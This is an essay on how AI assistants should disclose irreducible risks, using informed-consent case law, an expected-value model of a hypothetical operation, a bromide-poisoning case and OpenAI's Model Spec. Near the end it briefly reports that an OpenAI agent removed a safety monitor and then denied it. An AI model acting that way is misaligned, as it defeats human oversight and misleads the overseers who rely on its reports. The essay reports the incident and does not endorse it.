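# How AI assistants should disclose irreducible risks while respecting user autonomy

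## What irreducible risks are and what informed consent asks for

An irreducible risk is the chance of harm that remains after every reasonable precaution. A surgeon can operate without a mistake and still leave a patient with nerve damage, and a woman can take a contraceptive pill exactly as directed and still develop a blood clot. Someone who faces such a risk can only accept it or choose something else. Over the twentieth century, the medical profession came to accept that doctors should tell patients about these risks and let them decide. This doctrine is called informed consent, which means permission that a competent person gives voluntarily after hearing and understanding what matters to the decision.

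People now also ask AI assistants about operations and drugs. These are systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions or act on a person's behalf. What an assistant should say about an irreducible risk, to an adult who has the right to decide, is a newer question. Informed consent is the natural place to start, but the doctrine developed around professionals who examine and operate on people, and an assistant usually does neither.

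### Irreducible and avoidable risk

In *Chester v. Afshar* (2004), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a risk that was almost entirely irreducible. Mr Afshar, a neurosurgeon, operated on three discs in Miss Chester's lower back without warning her that the operation could damage the cauda equina, the bundle of nerves below the end of the spinal cord. She woke with impaired movement and feeling, and six years later she was still partly disabled. Mr Afshar put the chance of such damage at about 0.9%. His own expert witness put nerve damage and other serious risks together at 1 to 2%. Mr Afshar had operated with proper skill. Lord Hope, one of the five judges, cited evidence that the injury occurred at random however careful the surgeon was, so that Miss Chester would have faced the same risk on any date and with any surgeon.

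Lord Bingham described how the case might have been different if another surgeon or form of surgery would have lowered the risk, or if the patient could have lowered it herself by losing weight or giving up smoking. Part of the risk would then have been avoidable, and a useful warning would have included how to reduce it.

Product law makes the same distinction. Geistfeld (1997), in *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, defines unavoidable risks as those that remain when people design, make and use a product properly. He contrasts them with risks that a user can reduce, such as burns from a caustic drain opener. Rubber gloves cut the chance of a hand burn serious enough for medical treatment by about 6 in 100,000. In the study he cites, 82% of participants said they would wear gloves once they knew this, even though they valued the nuisance at about 17 cents a bottle. That warning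 succeeds if people put the gloves on. Geistfeld also cites an estimate that each year 1 in 2,000 women on contraceptive pills is hospitalized for blood clotting. No similar precaution is available for that risk, so a warning can only help a woman decide whether to take the pill, given its benefits and the other methods open to her.

Most activities carry both reducible and irreducible risks, and telling them apart takes some judgement. A risk is irreducible only relative to an option, since a patient can avoid the risk of nerve damage from an operation by declining it. Whether a risk is irreducible also depends on current technique and on which precautions count as reasonable, because people could often reduce a risk slightly further at absurd expense. So an assistant that describes a risk as irreducible has already judged which precautions are worth taking. If it wrongly calls a risk irreducible,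 the user may put up with a harm that was easy to prevent, while the opposite mistake may leave the user thinking that a good enough surgeon can eliminate the danger.

### The chance that the answer is wrong

A person who asks an assistant about an operation also runs the risk that the answer is wrong, which is separate from the risks of the operation. Suppose an assistant gives the chance of nerve damage as 1 in 200 when it is really 1 in 50. The user can make such an error less likely to matter by asking the surgeon or reading a clinical guideline, though checking doesn't make the operation any safer. The risk of a wrong answer is therefore mostly like an avoidable risk, and an instruction such as "confirm this figure with your surgeon" suits it. Some of the risk remains after any checking, and more remains for a user who has nobody to ask.

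American law on doctors seems to treat these risks separately as well. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences*, discuss AI tools that record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Doctors must typically disclose a treatment's material risks, roughly those that would matter to the patient's decision, but with a few exceptions they have no legal duty to disclose that AI helped form the recommendation. Gerke and Simon think doctors' ethical duty to disclose the note-taking tools and their risks is probably wider than any legal one. One such risk is that a doctor later bases a diagnosis on a mistaken transcript.

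An assistant that discloses one of these risks has not disclosed the other. A user who reads that AI makes mistakes learns nothing about the operation, and a precise complication rate does not show how far to trust that figure.

### The elements of informed consent

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults can by consenting "permit acts that would otherwise be rights violations". For example, a patient's consent permits a surgeon to make a cut that would otherwise be wrong. Bioethicists usually divide consent into five elements, which Beauchamp and Faden (1995) set out in *Informed Consent*.

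To give informed consent, a person must be competent, meaning able to understand the matter and decide it. Hawkins and Charland (2020) note in *Decision-Making Capacity* that the law in many Western countries presumes adults are competent. Someone must disclose the material information to the person, although courts have differed over how to decide what is material. The person must understand that information and decide voluntarily, without anyone else controlling the decision. Finally, the person must actually authorise what is proposed.

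Doctors have tended to treat informed consent as disclosure alone. Beauchamp and Faden report a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them. Only 26% mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and in answer to a related question only 9% mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. But a patient who hears an accurate explanation and stays silent has not consented. Beauchamp and Faden also warn against requiring full disclosure and complete understanding, since nobody could meet that standard.

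"Informed consent" has two senses, and only the second is of much use for thinking about assistants. Hospitals and regulators often mean an approval that satisfies the institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form. The other sense is an autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally permits something with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. One can occur without the other. A thoughtful sixteen-year-old may give an autonomous authorisation that the rules do not recognise, and an adult may sign a form without understanding it. No form governs a conversation with an assistant, so what matters there is whether the conversation leaves the user better able to decide.

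### Why consent matters

Lord Steyn said in the House of Lords that the rule requiring surgeons to obtain informed consent has two purposes. It tends to prevent injuries that patients were not prepared to risk, and it respects their autonomy and dignity. A systematic review of medical research, *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (2015), gives the same two goals.

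Nir Eyal, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (revised in 2025), finds difficulties with both arguments. The argument from protection is that patients usually know their own good better than a doctor does, and care about it more. Doctors' training teaches them little about a patient's work, faith or family. But patients know less medicine, and sometimes everyone around them can see that a refusal will harm them. This argument cannot easily explain why doctors must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a life-saving transfusion.

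Self-determination explains that case much better, but it does not easily explain another. Eyal imagines a patient who refuses a safe and urgent operation because of a factual mistake, with no time left to correct it. The refusal is uninformed, so on the usual account it is not autonomous, yet doctors still may not force the operation on the patient. One reply is that autonomy also means having the final say over certain matters, above all one's own body, whether or not one decides well. Eyal discusses five further justifications, including trust and the prevention of abuse, and thinks each has gaps too.

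The irreducible risk in *Chester* separates the two purposes. A warning would not have made the operation safer. The trial judge found that Miss Chester, if warned, would have postponed surgery and sought at least two more opinions, but did not find that she would have refused it permanently. Lord Bingham concluded that the surgeon's silence had not caused her injury in any ordinary sense and that she should receive no damages for it. Lord Steyn thought that her right to choose still needed a remedy, and the court found for her by three votes to two.

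The judges disagreed about causation and compensation, but all of them accepted that Mr Afshar should have warned her. Their disagreement still shows that disclosing an irreducible risk protects fewer people than other warnings do. Information about the drain opener protects nearly everyone who acts on it, whereas information about an irreducible risk protects only people who would choose differently if they knew about it, and who they are depends on what they care about. Self-determination therefore has to provide more of the reason for disclosing an irreducible risk, so it matters what autonomy means.

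### Autonomy and the support it needs

Eyal quotes a standard bioethics account in which an autonomous person acts freely in accordance with a self-chosen plan. Autonomy here means that a person decides by their own judgment, with adequate understanding and without control by others, and has the final say. This does not imply that the best decision is one a person makes alone, though it is easy to assume so.

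Wilkinson and Levy (2024), in *Scaffolding informed consent*, argue that hardly anyone decides alone. Couples divide up remembering birthdays and bills. In experiments, people believe they understand zips and flush toilets until someone asks them to explain how they work, and one interpretation is that they were relying on other people's knowledge. Wilkinson and Levy extend the point to values. A person may sincerely value equality or freedom but have only a vague idea of what it requires in a hard case, and they work out the detail by talking to and watching people they trust. Doctors who cut a patient off from this support therefore leave the patient less able to act on their own values. On this "scaffolded" view, respect for autonomy includes a duty to provide support.

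Wilkinson and Levy hold that other people's thinking can form part of a person's decision itself. This goes further than relational theories of autonomy, which stress that social relationships make a person capable of self-government.

In *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025) apply this to large language models, the technology behind current assistants. They propose that patients first talk to a physician, then question a clinically validated model at their own pace. The model would write a report on the patient's concerns and apparent misunderstandings, which the physician would review before obtaining consent. The proposal is appealing partly because patients hold back questions they think are too trivial for a doctor's time.

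Allen and colleagues raise serious objections to their own proposal. Patients may defer too readily to a computer's output, a tendency known as automation bias. When a model helps someone weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, the order and wording of its questions may determine how much weight they give each.

Their argument is philosophical, and they report no trial of the design they propose. Their claim that support is part of autonomy itself is open to dispute, but they point out that someone who rejects it can still accept that help with statistics and options makes for better decisions. If this weaker claim is right, an assistant does not respect a user's autonomy simply by staying out of the way, because a user left confused is less able to choose.

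### How an assistant differs from a doctor

Lord Bingham said that Mr Afshar owed his patient not only a warning but also care in examining her, assessing her case, advising her, operating and supervising her recovery. An AI assistant usually does only the advising.

An AI assistant has not examined the user and has only what the user chooses to type or upload. Mr Afshar, by contrast, had a referral letter that recorded Miss Chester's wish to avoid surgery, and he spent about 15 minutes examining her and 30 talking with her. Allen and colleagues add that a text-based model cannot detect visible signs of confusion or distress, though they expect systems with audio and video to narrow that gap.

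An assistant also does not usually intervene. The American Medical Association's definition of informed consent, which Gerke and Simon quote, ends in a patient's agreement to "a specific medical intervention". Asking an assistant a question does not authorise one. An assistant that books a surgical appointment comes a little closer, but the surgeon still has to obtain consent. Of the five elements of informed consent, authorisation mostly happens outside the conversation with the assistant, but the assistant can affect the others, especially disclosure and understanding.

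Its duties are uncertain for the same reason. Gerke and Simon note that the legal doctrine typically covers a procedure or treatment, so it is unclear what, if anything, it requires of a system that only gives information. The companies' own statements imply different duties. According to Analytics Insight's *OpenAI Clears the Air*, OpenAI tells users in its October 2025 terms not to seek tailored advice that requires a licence unless a suitable professional is involved. Its head of health AI, Karan Singhal, added that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice but would go on helping people to understand health information. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI makes a voluntary and fairly general commitment to give users of products such as ChatGPT "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information".

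An assistant also typically finds out how things went only if the user comes back and reports it, whereas a surgeon sees the patient afterwards and can learn from a bad result.

Finally, an assistant's disclosure policy affects a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a single framework for everything that users ask, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) plays a similar role for that company's models, apart from some specialised ones. In this respect an assistant resembles a product label. Geistfeld observes that every buyer gets the same warning and that reading it takes attention, so a good label has to suit the average consumer. Unlike a label, an assistant can ask what a particular user cares about and answer accordingly. But its faults also affect many users. Miss Chester said that when she asked about the risks, Mr Afshar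 replied that he had not crippled anybody yet. That remark misled one patient, whereas the same breezy reassurance from a widely used assistant would reach everyone who asked.

### The operation case

In a hypothetical case, an adult asks an assistant about an elective operation that relieves pain in 80 of 100 people. Even when the surgeon performs it perfectly, it leaves 1 in 200 with permanent nerve damage. Physiotherapy relieves pain in 50 of 100 people and does not carry that risk.

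## Which risks an assistant should mention

The operation described above has risks other than nerve damage. Most operations carry some chance of infection, a blood clot or a bad reaction to the anaesthetic, along with many rarer harms. An answer that covered all of them would be too long to use, so an assistant needs a way to choose which to mention. Courts have had to decide which risks doctors should mention since the 1950s. They began by asking what doctors usually tell patients, and many now ask what patients would want to know.

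### From doctors' custom to patients' concerns

English law at first let the medical profession decide which risks to mention. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient, John Bolam, fractured his pelvis when doctors gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Nobody had warned him about the risk of fracture, which an expert put at about 1 in 10,000. The judge told the jury that doctors are not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what they did as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

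The Bolam test makes sense for questions of technique, where doctors know more than anyone else. In *Sidaway* (1985) the House of Lords largely applied it to warnings too. An operation for neck and arm pain had left Amy Sidaway severely disabled. Her surgeon had probably warned her about damage to a nerve root but not about damage to the spinal cord, a risk of less than 1%. She lost because a responsible body of neurosurgeons would not have mentioned it either. Lord Bridge added that some risks are so serious that a court could require a warning whatever doctors customarily did, and gave a 10% chance of a stroke as an example. Only Lord Scarman wanted to replace custom with a test based on the patient.

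He took that test from an American case, *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury became paralysed below the waist after back surgery and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon put the chance of paralysis from such surgery at around 1%, and testified that mentioning it might frighten patients away from operations they needed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that a risk is material when it would probably matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position who was deciding on treatment. The earlier American decisions it cited followed no consistent percentage. One required doctors to disclose a 1% chance of hearing loss, while another did not require them to disclose a 1.5% chance of losing an eye.

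The High Court of Australia went further in *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since childhood, and Christopher Rogers operated on it to improve its appearance and perhaps restore some sight. She then developed sympathetic ophthalmia, a condition in which injury to one eye inflames the other, and lost nearly all the sight in her good eye. The risk was about 1 in 14,000. Whitaker had questioned Rogers incessantly about complications and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery, but she never asked whether operating on one eye could harm the other. The court held that Rogers should still have told her about the risk.

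The UK Supreme Court brought British law up to date in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery has diabetes, which makes a large baby more likely. In a vaginal delivery she faced a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's shoulders are too wide for the mother's pelvis. Dr McLellan, her doctor, did not mention this risk, although Mrs Montgomery had raised concerns about a vaginal delivery. Dr McLellan thought the chance of grave harm to the baby was very small. She also believed that women who heard about shoulder dystocia would choose a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interest. Complications during the delivery left Mrs Montgomery's son with serious disabilities.

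The Scottish courts followed *Bolam* and *Sidaway* and rejected the claim, partly because doctors usually resolve shoulder dystocia with simple procedures and the chance of severe injury to the baby was "tiny". The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because shoulder dystocia is a major emergency for the mother whatever happens to the baby, and the risks of a planned caesarean were very small by comparison. Dr McLellan had explained that she didn't mention the risk because she expected women who knew about it to choose differently. The court took this to show that the information mattered to their choice.

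Tan's *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* describes the decision as a famous departure from *Sidaway* because the Bolam test no longer governs the advice a doctor gives. The judges reasoned that medical training does not determine how much a doctor is inclined to discuss. Two doctors who agree entirely about the medicine may tell patients different amounts simply because one respects patients more, and both would have passed the Bolam test.

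### The two limbs of the test

Under *Montgomery*, doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and about any reasonable alternatives to the treatment. A risk counts as material on either of two conditions. The first is that a reasonable person facing the same decision would probably think it significant. The second is that the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this particular patient probably would. Ms Whitaker's case shows why the second condition is needed. Perhaps most people would ignore a risk of 1 in 14,000, but anyone who had listened to her knew how much she feared for her good eye.

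The UK Supreme Court refused to reduce materiality to a percentage because the significance of a risk also depends on what the harm is, what it would do to the patient's life, how much the patient wants the benefit, and what the alternatives are and how risky they are. Lady Hale, in a separate opinion, said that nobody can assess a procedure in isolation from its alternatives. She also described Dr McLellan's view of caesareans as a value judgment, on which medical opinion had no special authority.

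That left open which alternatives a doctor has to mention. The UK Supreme Court answered this in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch went to hospital with chest pain, but his cardiologist did not think his symptoms fitted a standard diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation close to the heart. When she saw him again after a second admission, he told her he had no pain, so she did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him the drugs were an option. Some doctors would have prescribed them, but the family lost because a responsible body of medical opinion supported her decision.

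The Bolam test still determines which alternative treatments count as reasonable. The court gave the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, only four of which the doctor considers reasonable, a view supported by responsible medical opinion. The doctor need not mention the other six, but must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks of all four, and of having no treatment if that is also reasonable. The court's reasons included not bombarding patients with information and not requiring doctors to describe treatments they consider clinically inappropriate.

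An assistant can only partly apply this rule. The doctor in the court's example examined the patient and ran tests before dropping six of the options. An assistant has usually done neither, so it has weaker grounds for dropping any. It also isn't offering to provide the treatment, so it is less awkward for it to mention an option that many doctors would reject. But long answers are as much of a problem for its users as for patients. A sensible compromise might be to take the main options from clinical guidelines and add that an examination could rule some out or bring in others.

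### What a disclosure is worth

The operation case shows what a percentage leaves out. Suppose that pain relief is worth 1 to a particular person, and that permanent nerve damage would cost them L. An L of 20 means that the damage would be 20 times as bad as the relief would be good. With an 80% chance of relief and a 1 in 200 chance of nerve damage, surgery has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.005L. Physiotherapy, with a 50% chance of relief, has an expected value of 0.5. Surgery is better when

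0.8 − 0.005L > 0.5, that is, when L < 60.

The last column of the table shows how much a person gains by learning about the nerve damage, assuming they would otherwise have chosen surgery.

| Cost of nerve damage (L) | Value of surgery | Value of physiotherapy | Better choice | Gain from knowing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Surgery | 0 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Surgery | 0 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.5 | Equal | 0 |
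| 100 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Physiotherapy | 0.2 |
| 200 | −0.20 | 0.5 | Physiotherapy | 0.7 |

If the nerve serves the hand, a professional violinist might well put L above 60, while someone whose pain makes every day miserable might put it far below. The same 1 in 200 risk changes the violinist's decision but not the other person's, and neither of them is making a mistake.

The threshold depends on the benefit as well as the risk, because it equals the advantage of surgery over physiotherapy, here 0.3, divided by the chance of harm. In Ms Whitaker's case the chance was 1 in 14,000, so an advantage of 0.3 would give a threshold of 4,200, which few harms would reach. But she had lived with one good eye for decades and had much less to gain. If the advantage were only 0.01, the threshold would fall to 140, and a person could easily think that going blind was 140 times as bad as the modest improvement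 was good. These advantage figures are invented, but they suggest how a court could reasonably find so rare a risk material.

An assistant can also mislead someone about a risk by leaving out an option. Suppose it mentions the nerve damage but not physiotherapy, so the user compares surgery only with doing nothing, which relieves nobody's pain. Surgery then looks better whenever L is below 160. Someone with an L of 100 would know the risk accurately and still choose surgery, although physiotherapy would suit them better. This supports Lady Hale's point about alternatives.

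The calculation is crude. It leaves out recovery time, cost, and the option of trying physiotherapy first and operating only if that fails. It also assumes that people should weigh harms strictly in proportion to their probability, which some would reject for a catastrophe. And it is narrower than the legal test, because a person can attach significance to a risk that doesn't change their decision. At an L of 50, for example, surgery still comes out ahead, but the risk removes 0.25 of its 0.3 advantage, and the person would surely attach significance to that.

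Mentioning a risk also takes readers' time and distracts them from the rest of the answer. Suppose one sentence about nerve damage leaves each reader worse off by 0.001 on the same scale, and that a fraction q of the people who ask have an L of 100 while everyone else is below 60. The average gain is 0.2q, which exceeds 0.001 when q is more than 1 in 200. If the chance of nerve damage were instead 1 in a million, knowing it would change the decision only for someone with an L above 300,000, and the sentence would almost certainly do more harm than good. A hundred such sentences would do real harm, because readers could miss the one about a 1 in 200 chance of nerve damage.

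An assistant should therefore prioritize risks that could change many users' decisions, or that would matter greatly to a few, and leave out those that would help the decision too little to justify the attention they take. This is roughly what the first limb of *Montgomery* requires, except that it explicitly accounts for the effort of reading. But under this rule, disclosure matters only if it improves decisions, while the law also protects people's right to know what they are agreeing to, even when they would agree anyway. A user with an L of 10 may still want to know about the nerve damage, perhaps to prepare for it. So the rule is better for deciding what goes in the first answer than for deciding what a user may find out, and an assistant should disclose the remaining risks to anyone who asks.

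### From the doctor's duty to the assistant's

So far this borrows a standard from doctors without showing that it applies to assistants. The argument that it does apply has four premises:

1. A competent adult is entitled to decide which risks to take with their own body and affairs.
2. People cannot weigh a risk they don't know about, so an adviser who leaves out a material risk takes part of the decision away from them.
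3. Anyone who advises on a decision, and can see that the other person may rely on the advice, should take reasonable care to mention the material risks.
4. An assistant that answers a question about whether to have an operation is advising in this sense, and its developer can see that users rely on such answers.

The assistant should therefore take reasonable care to mention material risks. In practice, this obligation falls on the company that designs and trains the assistant. The conclusion is about how assistants ought to behave, and a court might not enforce it.

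The first two premises come almost directly from *Montgomery*. The third is more contestable. English law holds doctors, solicitors and financial advisers liable for careless advice, but usually only when they have taken on responsibility for it. AI companies try to avoid taking on that responsibility, as OpenAI's terms of use show. Such terms may well settle the companies' legal position, but they matter less ethically, because a company that knows people will rely on its medical answers can't prevent this by telling them not to.

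The duty to warn has already spread beyond interventions to advice. Mrs Montgomery's doctor did not disclose a risk of vaginal delivery, which is what happens if nobody intervenes, and should have discussed a planned caesarean with her as the alternative. The complaint in *McCulloch* was also about advice, and concerned a drug that the doctor did not prescribe. These cases answer the objection that the duty exists to make it permissible for a surgeon to cut into someone's body, and so has no role in a conversation with an assistant that only produces text.

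The objection does limit the duty. Dr McLellan was responsible for Mrs Montgomery's care throughout her pregnancy and labour, so she had to raise dangers her patient had never asked about. An assistant has taken on only the question it was asked, so it need not list the complications of surgery to someone who asks where to park at the hospital.

People can only look for risks they suspect. This weakens the objection that an assistant's users, unlike a patient who depends on one surgeon, can search the web, try a rival product or ask a doctor. Ms Whitaker asked repeatedly about complications but not about the one that blinded her. The judges in *Montgomery* thought it unrealistic to rely on questions from patients who may not know that there is anything to ask about. They also treated the spread of medical information online as a reason to inform patients more fully, since it showed that people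 can understand such information.

The objection is stronger when someone else is certain to give the warning later. A user who goes ahead with the operation will meet a surgeon who is legally required to mention nerve damage, so an assistant's omission may do little harm. A person who changes their diet or buys a chemical online has no one in the surgeon's position to warn them.

Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe such a case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and, after consulting ChatGPT, had replaced it for three months with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide is toxic when it builds up in the body. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. His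 blood appeared to contain 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, against a normal range of about 1 to 7.

His doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what ChatGPT replied. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model, what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning, and ChatGPT did not ask why they wanted to know, as they thought a medical professional would have. The omission mattered because bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products but not in food. One case cannot show how often this happens, and later models may well answer differently.

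The risk of bromide poisoning was avoidable, unlike the risk of nerve damage in the operation case. The man could have avoided poisoning completely by not eating sodium bromide. The benefit of bromide over its alternatives was about zero, so a warning would have been decisive at almost any value of L in the calculation above. A bromide warning is easy to justify because, like the warning on the drain opener, it helps nearly everyone who acts on it.

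A third objection is that the reasonable person does not exist. In the operation case, no single value of L is reasonable for every patient. If a company picks one, it risks presenting the majority's priorities as good sense, and a violinist or a Jehovah's Witness will get answers designed for somebody else. The company also has to decide for millions of strangers, while a jury considers one patient in one set of circumstances.

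This criticism of the phrase is fair, but the threshold calculation suggests a way around it. An assistant needs only a rough idea of how many people in the user's position would take the risk seriously, not knowledge of what a reasonable person would choose. A company could get that estimate by asking people. If 5% of patients would choose physiotherapy because of the risk of nerve damage, the risk belongs in the answer even though 95% would not. An assistant can also mention a risk without knowing the user's L, because users who know about the risk can apply their own.

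None of the three objections defeats the argument, though the first narrows the duty and the second makes it less pressing where a professional will give the warning later. The third premise is the easiest to reject, because someone who thinks only a professional relationship creates a duty to warn can accept everything else and deny the conclusion. Even without that duty, an assistant that left out material risks would be giving poor advice.

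### When an agent acts

The analogy with doctors becomes closer when an assistant acts for the user. An agent can send an email, delete files, buy a ticket or transfer money, and some of these actions cannot be undone. Like surgery, they would be wrong without permission. The user has to authorise the action, often in the conversation, so every element of informed consent applies. The objection about intervention is also no longer persuasive.

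Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, the assistant was to explain certain things before a sensitive or irreversible action so that the user could give "informed consent". These were what information it would send, who would receive it, and whether anything about the recipient or the request looked suspicious. More generally, the assistant was to minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, and avoid "bad surprises", defined as unexpected and lasting bad outcomes that the user might not have intended to allow.

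In one of the document's examples, a user wants an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of promotional emails. A good agent warns that a mistake could be hard to undo. It offers to show the list before unsubscribing and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. These options let the user avoid most of the risk, so the agent hardly needs to ask whether the user accepts it.

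Other actions carry a risk that the agent can't remove, however careful it is. An agent may book exactly the non-refundable flight the user asked for, and the user may still fall ill and lose the money. In another of the document's examples, the user asks for a business trip to London, and the agent confirms the dates, the hotel area, a budget of $4,000 and the account it will pay from, but doesn't mention whether the user can cancel the bookings. By the standard in *Montgomery* it probably should, since many people would weigh a flexible fare against a cheaper fixed one.

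An agent may also ask for consent far more often than a surgeon does, perhaps dozens of times in an afternoon, whereas a patient may consent to one operation in ten years. OpenAI warned that frequent confirmations could get users into the habit of approving everything, and proposed that the user and assistant agree in advance on what the agent may do, how much it may spend, and when it must stop to ask. The agent can probably balance disclosure against the user's attention best by interrupting only for actions that are both irreversible and seriously harmful if they go wrong.

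### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

The October 2025 Model Spec also included something close to a materiality test. Under the heading "Do not lie", it asked the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, especially about whatever "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". This included possible side effects of its advice, particularly those the request did not clearly imply. The assistant was to summarise the main points first when there was a lot to report, and offer the details on request, so that users could stay in control "without being overwhelmed". The operation case calls for much the same compromise between completeness and people's limited attention.

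The wording resembles the first limb of *Montgomery*, but the document counted an omission as a lie only if the assistant deliberately withheld something that would materially change the user's understanding. *Montgomery* requires reasonable care, so it also covers a doctor who forgets to mention a risk. The bromide answer looks more like a careless omission than a deliberate one. If so, it doesn't meet the document's definition of lying, though the duty to be forthright could still cover it.

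The documents differ most over who may allow an assistant to leave a risk unmentioned. A patient can decline to hear about a risk, but a hospital cannot lawfully tell its surgeons to keep material risks from patients. The October 2025 rule against misleading users was a default. OpenAI, the user or a developer (a business building its own product on OpenAI's models) could override it with an explicit instruction. So a cosmetic surgery company could in principle instruct its assistant not to discuss complications. OpenAI's usage policies did prohibit certain kinds of deception, but its commitment on safety-critical information applied only to its own products. It encouraged other developers to follow the same principle but did not require them to.

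A developer can have good reasons to restrict what an assistant discusses. The developer of a recipe app may not want its assistant to talk about surgery at all, and a user who gets no answer knows to ask elsewhere. An answer that describes an operation's benefits but omits its dangers is much worse, because it looks complete. The same document ranked refusing to answer above lying by omission, although in a passage about protecting confidential information. That ranking would also suit the surgery company's assistant. If it isn't allowed to discuss complications, it should say so rather than present the operation as free of them.

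OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and the new version has longer guidance on controlling and communicating side effects.

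That guidance also has less authority than it used to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found that OpenAI had moved the control and communication of side effects from the "root" level, which nobody outside the company can override, to the "user" level, which explicit instructions can override. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but also reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus thought it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. That seems right for users who knowingly accept a side effect, but it is less reassuring if a developer gives the instruction and the user never sees it.

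Another new passage comes closer to the spirit of *Montgomery*. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or "overlooked consequences", and raise these when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made. Dr McLellan did something similar when she predicted that her patients would choose a caesarean and acted to prevent it. In the operation case, the passage suggests mentioning the risk of nerve damage even to a user who asks only about recovery times, then leaving the choice to them. But "when appropriate" doesn't specify which consequences to raise. A 1 in 200 risk that matters to a minority of users is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples give little help with such cases because their answers are obvious.

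These documents describe how models are intended to behave. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. A week earlier, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it, a clear failure to report a side effect.

### What matters to this particular user

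The second part of the *Montgomery* test depends on knowing what matters to the person. Doctors learn this by talking with the patient, and the UK Supreme Court treated that dialogue as part of the duty. An assistant can learn it by asking the user or from what the user has already said.

Questions take up attention too. The October 2025 Model Spec told the assistant to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and usually to attempt an answer while saying what further information would improve it. This seems about right for the operation case, where the assistant can mention the nerve damage straight away because the user can judge its importance without explaining anything. A question is more useful when there are too many risks to list and the answer would change which ones the assistant mentions. "Is there anything you especially need to be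 able to do afterwards?" takes a few seconds to read and might bring up the violin. Asking about purpose can matter even more. If the man who ate bromide had been asked why he wanted to replace chloride, the answer "food" would have shown which warning he needed.

Assistants such as ChatGPT can now draw on earlier conversations, which can make it unnecessary to ask the user a question. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new Spec has a section on how models should use memories, past chats and context from other tools. Mowshowitz summarises the section's advice as adjusting to what is known about the user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information.

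Under the legal test, doctors are responsible for what they should reasonably be aware of as well as what they know. If the same standard applied to assistants, having memory would give them a greater duty to their users. An assistant with no record of the violinist's job could reasonably present the risk of nerve damage as it would to anyone, but one that had helped her prepare for concerts all year would have much less excuse for putting that risk at the bottom of a list.

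An assistant can also be misled by what it remembers about a user. The violinist may have stopped playing, or she may be asking on behalf of her father. Unlike a surgeon, an assistant often has to guess who the patient is. According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec, models should preferably work context in silently or naturally where possible. This makes answers smoother, but if the assistant silently gives more weight to one risk because of an old conversation, the user has no chance to correct it. When a remembered fact changes which risks the assistant mentions, it would usually be better to state the fact briefly, for example "since you play the violin".

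Privacy complicates this, because other people may see the answer. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the new Spec. A user tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant, and in a later conversation asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The message should not mention the pregnancy. But if she asks privately whether a medicine is safe, an answer that ignored her pregnancy could leave out the risk she most needs to know about. An assistant can respect her privacy in both conversations by using the fact in its answer to her and keeping it out of anything it writes for someone else.

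## When a risk may be left unsaid

Law and medical ethics recognise four cases in which a doctor may leave a material risk unsaid. Under therapeutic privilege, the doctor withholds a risk because disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. In a waiver, the patient asks not to be told. In an emergency, the patient cannot take part in the decision and treatment cannot wait. In postponement, the doctor waits until the patient is ready to hear about the risk. Only therapeutic privilege leaves a competent adult uninformed without their agreement, so it needs the strongest justification.

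### The conditions for therapeutic privilege

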